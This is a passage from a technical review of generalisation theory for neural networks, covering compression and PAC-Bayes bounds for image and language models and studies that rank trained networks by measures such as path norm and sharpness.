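| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
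| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the much better bounds in the last column explain little. To get these bounds, they trained a network on one part of the data, centred the prior on the trained network, and computed the bound on the rest of the data. They got the best bounds when they hardly changed the network after the first stage. In that case the rest of the data serves as an ordinary test set, so the bound confirms good predictions without limiting the complexity of what the network learned.

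Pretraining on a different data set makes the bound more informative about the later training. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, because the adjustment to the new task had a shorter description. The bound still does not explain how the network learned from ImageNet.

All these guarantees apply to the compressed network, not the original. They are also stronger for models with fewer parameters, although larger models tend to predict better. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a different way of compressing networks might give larger models the stronger guarantees.

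### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. The tokens in a text depend on one another, and log-loss has no upper limit, whereas the Occam bound needs independent examples and a bounded loss. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by treating each document as one example, whose loss is the average over its tokens. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

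(1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the loss on any token is at most 19 bits. The Occam bound multiplies its square root by the range of possible losses. A larger α narrows this range and so reduces the complexity term, but it also worsens the predictions.

They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. Training changed each chosen weight matrix only by a product of two thin matrices, whose entries in turn lay in a random subspace. The results for the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, were:

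| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on log-loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured log-loss on held-out text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Bound on the rate at which the top guess is wrong | 96.4% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Bound on the rate at which the top 100 guesses all miss | 58.3% | 100% | 99.8% |

The guarantee is non-vacuous only for a much worse model than the one people would use. Lotfi and colleagues note that the compressed model often produced ungrammatical text. They also report that the bounds improve with model size, but their evidence is slight. The bounds for models of 354 to 849 million parameters were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly below the smallest model's 12.12, with no steady trend. The bounds on the accuracy of the model's top guess did not clearly improve. Lotfi and colleagues tuned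 the smallest model most thoroughly, so the larger ones might have done better with equal tuning.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up by Lotfi and several of the same colleagues, counts tokens instead of documents. Because tokens depend on one another, it considers each token's loss given the text before it. A data set has far more tokens than documents, so the model needs less compression, and the bounds are non-vacuous for quantised models that write good text, the largest being Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. However, the guarantee is narrower because it covers new continuations of the contexts in the training data, whereas the document-level bound covers new documents.

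*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) examines models whose size and training data grow together so as to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The number of parameters per token then stays roughly constant, and is commonly estimated at one for every 20 tokens. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the model's description takes 0.2 bits per training token at any model size, and the square root in the Occam bound stays at about 0.26. The paper's bound also depends on how much the loss varies between tokens and how much quantisation worsens the predictions. Both decrease as models grow, so the bound improves with scale. A guarantee can therefore hold for models with billions of parameters, but it depends on having many tokens per parameter, whereas the example network has 20 parameters per image.

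### From a certified substitute to the original network

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, transfer a guarantee from a substitute, or surrogate, to the original network. Whenever the original misclassifies an image, either the surrogate misclassifies it too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

true error of original ≤ true error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

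A short description or a PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term on the right. Estimating the second term requires only new, unlabelled images, because we can check whether two networks agree without knowing the correct labels. The original network can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

For a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, the results at 99% confidence were:

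| Type of surrogate | Bound for the surrogate | Bound for the original |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Randomised network (PAC-Bayes) | 14.0% | 28.1% |

Disagreement adds about 14 or 15 percentage points in each case. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

The bound covers only the later part of the surrogates' training, after they had already trained on half or more of their training data. The compressed surrogate needed only about 0.03 kB for its later adjustments, and Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that these hardly improved it. Lotfi and colleagues' objection to priors trained on part of the data therefore applies here. The best bound for the original network, 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, so this bound did not measure complexity.

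The method is mainly useful when labels are scarce. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. With labels for those images, an ordinary test would have bounded the original network's error at about 6.4%. The method can also certify that a compressed model is a safe replacement for the original. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that storing the weights in 4 bits could raise the error by at most about 2 percentage points, although they had no informative bound on the error of either version.

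### Prequential regret as a description length

The receiver of a prequential code ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, so part of the codelength plausibly describes the network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) take that part to be the prequential regret, which they calculate as the codelength minus the final network's log-loss on the training labels.

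Suppose that training is deterministic, the images are fixed, and the labels vary as they would in the population. The final weights then follow a probability distribution, and weights with probability t have a description length of log₂(1/t) bits. By Bayes' rule, 1/t is the probability of the labels given the final weights, divided by their true probability given the images alone. Yang and colleagues assume that the trained network assigns the training labels a probability at least as high as their probability given the final weights. The description length is then at most the number of bits saved by encoding the labels with the network's probabilities instead of the true ones. On average, no code, including the prequential code, is shorter than the one based on the true probabilities, so the expected description length is at most the expected regret.

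Nobody can check the assumption directly. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. The second condition is doubtful for exact weights, since changing one label will usually change at least the last digits of some weights. Also, even a complicated network can have a short description length. If the images fully determine the labels, only one outcome is possible and the length is zero.

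Yang and colleagues then derive a guarantee for a fixed pool of examples divided at random into a training set and a test set. Their description has to specify the division as well as the weights, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Because the description includes the division, the guarantee can exclude a test error only if a random division would produce it with probability below 1/N, where N is the number of possible divisions. Each division has probability 1/N, so no possible outcome is that rare. As stated, the theorems therefore never rule out a test error of 100%, even when the regret is zero.

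The experiments are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on subsets of 15,000 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size and random seed. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in log-loss or error rate. It put about 84% of pairs of networks in the right order. An estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The regret's correlation with the gap was also at least 0.9 on CIFAR-100, for 99 residual networks trained on all 50,000 images. More than half of those networks differed only in their random seed and in the strength of dropout, which regularises a network by switching off random units during training.

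These correlations are not very surprising, because the regret contains a kind of validation score. The code measures the network's loss on each block of images before the network trains on it, and the last block on CIFAR-100 contains about an eighth of the data. Subtracting the final training loss then gives nearly a direct estimate of the generalisation gap. The regret is therefore useful for comparing networks without permanently setting data aside, but the correlations are weak evidence that short descriptions cause good predictions.

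### Do these bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson, who helped develop the compression bounds for image and language models, uses them to argue that there is little mystery about why overparameterised networks predict well. Some of the experiments support this. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, no network that fitted them had a short description, and every error bound was 100%. Shuffling the pixels removed the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones, both in the bounds and in actual predictions. Training on small random batches also gave about the same bounds as using the full data set at each step, which suggests that the randomness of ordinary training is not essential to generalisation.

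*Position* (2025) objects that a numerically tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation, and that compression bounds are fragile measures of it. Ordinary networks often reach almost zero training error, so a bound computed from a compressed network with a high training error may reflect the quality of the compression more than anything about the original network. For example, the best compressed network in the ImageNet result took 46.3 kB, for which the Occam formula allows a gap of about 32 percentage points. Most of the bound of about 94% must therefore come from the compressed network's own training errors.

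Wilson's argument succeeds against the claim that classical theory is uninformative about models with more parameters than examples, because the bounds are counterexamples. But the bounds don't fully explain why ordinary networks predict as well as they do. A short description is sufficient for a small gap but may not be necessary, and the bounds do not explain why training finds compressible functions. They also leave most of the performance unexplained, since a guarantee of 58% on CIFAR-10 is compatible with a network far worse than those people train. Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were only "scratching the surface" of an explanation.

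### What transfers to trained networks

The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks of any size, including singular ones, if the examples are independent, the loss is bounded and the code or prior is fixed in advance. Applying them to language models requires the adjustments for dependent tokens and unbounded log-loss. Bounds based on prequential regret require a further assumption that nobody can verify.

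Computing a good bound usually requires training a special compressed or randomised network, which is practical but takes extra work. Evaluating the bound afterwards can be quick. For OpenWebText, sampling 10,000 documents reduced the time from three days on eight graphics processors to 45 minutes on one.

The bounds are informative for simple image tasks and less so for CIFAR-10, where the error bound of 58% is well below the 90% error rate of random guessing. For ImageNet and language models, they are non-vacuous but loose. Most of the bounds apply to a substitute for the original network. They can be extended to the original by measuring how often the two disagree, but this requires unlabelled data and makes the bounds looser.

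These guarantees distinguish true labels from random ones, but they have often ranked smaller networks above larger ones that predict better. Prequential regret ranked residual networks well in the one set of experiments so far, but it does not yet provide a useful guarantee.

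## How well the measures rank trained networks

A bound that is always a thousand times larger than the generalisation gap is useless as a guarantee, but it would still rank networks correctly. That would be enough for choosing between networks, and it might help explain why some predict better than others. Researchers test how well a measure ranks networks by training many of them, calculating the measure for each from the training data, and comparing the order of the values with the order of the gaps.

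### Two versions of Kendall's correlation

Shoham and colleagues tested their soft rank with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a measure unrelated to the gap, and −1 for an exactly reversed ranking.

A high τ can be misleading. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues imagine a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is random among networks of equal depth. Depth had a strong effect on the gap in their experiments, and two thirds of all pairs of networks differed in depth, so this measure would have a τ of 0.362. Yet it would not help anyone choose a batch size or a learning rate (the size of each training step).

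They therefore also use a controlled version, written Ψ, that changes one training setting at a time. For example, they calculate τ within each group of networks that differ only in batch size, then average over those groups. They do the same for each of the other settings and average the results. With seven settings, a measure that reflects only depth cannot score above 1/7, or about 0.14, and its actual Ψ was 0.11.

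### The first large comparison

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second data set, SVHN, brought the total to over 10,000 networks. Training stopped when the log-loss reached 0.01. Without a common stopping point, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

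The path norm was one of two kinds of measure that did comparatively well. To calculate it, we multiply the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, add up the products over all routes and take the square root of the sum. This sum is easy to compute by squaring every weight, running the network once on an input of ones and adding up the outputs. Unlike the sum of squared weights, the path norm stays the same if we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones.

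Sharpness measures how easily a change in the weights worsens the fit. Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest change that kept the training error at or below 10%. Their PAC-Bayes measure uses random changes, and their sharpness measure uses the most harmful change they could find. Both divide the length of the weight vector by the size of the permitted change. Another version of sharpness scales the change to each weight's size.

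The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the controlled scores for depth and dropout alone:

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (upper bound) | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
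| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The VC dimension and the parameter count have negative scores because they rise with depth and width, while the deeper and wider networks usually had smaller generalization gaps. They score zero on the other five settings, which do not change the architecture.

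The spectral-norm bound ranked networks in the wrong order more often than not for each of the seven settings. Each extra layer multiplies the bound by another norm, but deeper networks generalised better. More dropout also reduced the gap but increased the norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training may make the norms grow. Reversing the measure would give a τ of 0.54, higher than any other measure, but most of this correlation comes from depth. Knowing which of two networks has the higher spectral measure removes about 22% of the uncertainty about which has the larger gap, but only 8% if we already know their depths.

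For comparison, the last row shows the score from using each network's true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Sharpness relative to weight size scored slightly higher than this on Ψ but much lower on τ. It was therefore good at predicting the effect of a single change in training, but less good at ranking networks that differed in several ways.

### Judging a measure by its worst failure

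A measure that does well on average can still be wrong every time in some cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged each measure by its worst result. They trained ten networks, with different random seeds, for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, width, depth, training set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They compared combinations that differed in only one setting, such as depths of 3 and 4. They ignored pairs of networks whose test errors were too close to tell apart reliably with 10,000 test images.

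Judged by its worst comparison, none of the 24 measures tested did better than random guessing, because each had at least one comparison in which it was wrong about every pair of networks that counted.

Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues had divided them by the square root of the set's size. But the product of the layers' Frobenius norms sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. A PAC-Bayes measure that allows for the size of each weight did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. For width, Dziugaite and colleagues had only 328 of 4,000 comparisons left after removing the noisy ones, because making these networks wider hardly changed their error.

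Some of these results conflict with the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than chance on average at predicting the effect of depth, whereas the path norm had scored 0.93 in the 2019 experiments. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, and the ranges of depth also differed. A measure's score therefore depends partly on which networks are tested, so the soft rank's τ of 0.84 in Shoham and colleagues' experiments doesn't show that it is better than sharpness.

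Whether one total failure matters depends on what the measure is for. Dziugaite and colleagues want a theory of generalisation, and a theory is at least incomplete if it predicts the wrong direction for the effect of an ordinary change. Someone who only wants to discard unpromising networks could accept occasional failures, and several measures were reliable in about 90% of the comparisons on SVHN.

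### Small changes in training

In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis call a measure fragile if small changes in training greatly alter its value or trend while the test error hardly changes. Their main example is the path norm. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
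|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Stays far smaller, near 0.1, with no steady trend |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts at 100,000 or more and falls about ten-thousandfold |

The test error was similar in all three cases. Changing the learning rate also reversed the effect of label noise on the path norm. When Zhang and Louis trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as they randomised more of the labels, but at 0.1 it rose.

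A possible reason comes from linear regression, where Zhang and Louis showed earlier that the same norm can level off or keep changing as data accumulate, depending on which of the many perfect fits the fitting procedure selects. The optimiser and learning rate may affect the path norm of a deep network in a similar way, though Zhang and Louis have not proved this.

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser when the optimiser changes the network's predictions, but they show that some measures also change when the predictions provably stay the same. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. In some of these networks, multiplying all the trained weights by the same number does not change the output. Zhang and Louis prove that we can then replace a fixed learning rate with an exponentially growing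 one, adjust the weight decay to match, and get the same function at every step, with larger weights. If the weights grow by an extra 0.05% per step, after 10,000 steps they are about 150 times as large as they would be with the fixed rate. In tests on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by orders of magnitude under such a schedule, while the test error barely changed.

One study measured fragility by comparing networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. Between two such networks, the PAC-Bayes measure typically differed by a factor of 1.7, the path norm by 2.9 and the distance from initialisation by 4.1. The product of spectral norms differed by a factor of about 10²⁸, because small differences multiply over many layers. The parameter count did not vary at all, but it therefore could not rank these networks, so stability alone is not evidence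 that a measure is useful.

### Easy and hard data sets

The PAC-Bayes measure depends less on the optimiser than the path norm does, but with the architecture and training settings fixed, its values were nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors on these datasets were far apart and fell at different rates as the training set grew. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the measure also stayed between about 12 and 13 regardless of how many labels were random.

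Zhang and Louis also measured how the two parts of Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds, the compressed network's training error and the KL divergence, change as the training set grows. The training error rose towards the compressed network's test error, which supports Zhang and Louis's objection that the bounds largely reflect the quality of the compression. The KL divergence hardly changed on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and they conclude that it does not reflect how much there is to learn.

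The fixed number of trainable dimensions, 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, helps explain the steady KL divergence, because it largely determines how long the description can be. Lotfi and colleagues normally search for the best number, which lets the description length vary more. Even when the description length is constant, the complexity term shrinks as data accumulate, because the bound divides the length by the number of examples.

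### A bound based on functions

Measures based on weights can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Valle-Pérez and Louis avoided this in 2020 with a PAC-Bayes bound that uses probabilities of functions instead. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights labels all n training examples correctly. The bound on the true error is

1 − exp(−(ln(1/P) + small terms) / (n − 1))

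This is almost the Occam bound for a predictor with no training errors, with ln(1/P) in place of the description length. The small terms depend on n and the confidence level. For 10,000 examples in two classes, a P of e^(−1000) gives a bound of about 10%. If random networks produced every labelling equally often, P would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be about 50%, the error rate of guessing.

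P is far too small to estimate by drawing random networks, so Zhang and Louis approximated it with the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. The resulting bound put the three data sets in the right order, rose steadily with label noise, and followed the shape of the test error as the training set grew. They also shuffled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network, and the test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14%. Shuffling each image differently at random destroyed the useful patterns, raising the error to about 50% and the bound to 53%.

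The bound's stability is weaker evidence for it than its ordering of data sets. The formula doesn't include the optimiser or the learning rate, so changing them cannot affect the bound. For the same reason, the bound can't rank two networks that share an architecture and a training set but were trained differently, as most of the 2019 comparisons required. It also cannot reflect feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the task, because the features of the Gaussian process are fixed in advance. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that feature learning can be crucial to how fast the error falls with more data. They propose the bound as a reference for testing other measures, and consider finding better measures based on functions an open problem.

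### Combining sharpness and complexity

A PAC-Bayes bound suggests that generalization depends jointly on how much the training loss rises when the weights change and how far the weights are from the prior. The 2019 measures combined these two quantities in one formula, and removing the norm from it made little difference. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (June 2026), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues examine whether the formula was the reason. They keep the two quantities separate and predict that one network will generalize better than another only when it is lower on both. Their contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong.

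They tested 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. The most reliable combination overall paired the function norm with sharpness under large weight changes, typically about half of each weight's size. The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average output. Like the bound based on functions, it is the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

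The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The last column follows from the other three:

| Network | Sharpness alone, pairs wrong | Function norm alone, pairs wrong | Both together, predictions wrong | Pairs without a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 13% | 26% | 1.5% | 37% |
| VGG13 | 21% | 24% | 2.8% | 42% |
| WideResNet | 6% | 11% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Vision transformer | 27% | 12% | 9.4% | 24% |
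| ResNet18, no normalisation | 19% | 16% | 1.5% | 33% |
| Vision transformer, no normalisation | 32% | 17% | 12.8% | 32% |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | 46% | 29% | 31.3% | 34% |

The contradiction rates are low partly because leaving out the pairs on which two measures disagree automatically removes many mistakes. For ResNet18, two measures with these individual error rates and unrelated mistakes would be wrong on about 5% of the pairs where they agreed. The actual rate is 1.5%, so the two do complement each other, but they give no answer for more than a third of the pairs.

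The size of the weight changes used to measure sharpness mattered a great deal. For ResNet18 without normalisation, pairing the length of the weight vector with the curvature at the trained weights gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%. Measuring the same kind of sharpness over larger changes reduced the rate to 3.4%. This may help explain why Hessian-based measures of flatness, which use only local curvature, have often done badly.

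The function norm also worked across different kinds of network. When Cheng and colleagues pooled six groups of networks from both data sets, its contradiction rate with large-scale sharpness was 2.7%, compared with 30.7% for the length of the weight vector. Part of this success may be because they measured the gap in loss instead of error rate. A network with large outputs is usually very confident, so each mistake on a new image adds a lot to its test loss. The function norm might therefore partly measure overconfidence and might rank networks less well by error rate.

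The combinations failed most clearly on WideResNet without normalisation, where the best of the 16 had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% for the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether fixing this requires better versions of the two measures or a third factor.

### Correlation and cause

A training setting can change both a measure and the gap even if the measure has no effect on the gap. More dropout, for example, might reduce the gap and separately increase the norms. Jiang and colleagues tried to detect such cases by checking whether a measure still gave information about the gap once they knew the values of one or two settings. Sharpness relative to weight size did best among the main measures, but it removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty in the least favourable case. Fixing two settings does not rule out the other five as common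 causes, but fixing all seven would have left nothing to compare.

Changing a measure directly gives stronger evidence. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, which finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A short vector then guarantees a low error, but multiplying the weights by ten after training changes no prediction. The length results from the data and the algorithm, and it predicts the error only if nobody changes it directly. The growing learning rate in Zhang and Louis's experiment has the same effect on deep networks. Large weights therefore do not in themselves cause errors, but a measure can still be a useful indicator under ordinary training.

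Another approach is to penalise the measure during training and see whether predictions improve. The results are also hard to interpret, because the penalty may make training more difficult, or may add nothing if ordinary training already keeps the measure low. A penalty can also improve predictions even if the measure ranks networks badly. Cheng and colleagues point out that weight decay often improves predictions, although the length of the weight vector ranks many collections of networks badly.

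### From image classifiers to language models

These four studies tested only image classifiers, trained on small pictures and almost always until they fitted the training data nearly perfectly. Large language models usually train on far more text than they can memorise, so their loss on new text is close to their training loss, which leaves little gap for the measures to rank. For these models, it matters more why one reaches a lower training loss than another, which the measures were not designed to explain.

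Cheng and colleagues left out the path norm and the spectral norm for vision transformers because neither extends naturally to that architecture. The combination of sharpness and function norm can be computed for transformers, but it was less accurate for them than for most of the convolutional networks.

The warning about weight size probably applies to language models. In standard attention, each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights changes the norms but not the score. Fine-tuning a language model repeatedly on a small data set is closer to the image experiments, because the model can memorise the examples and a real gap can open between training and test performance. Rankings from small image networks are a reason to test sharpness and the function norm in that setting, but not evidence that either will work.
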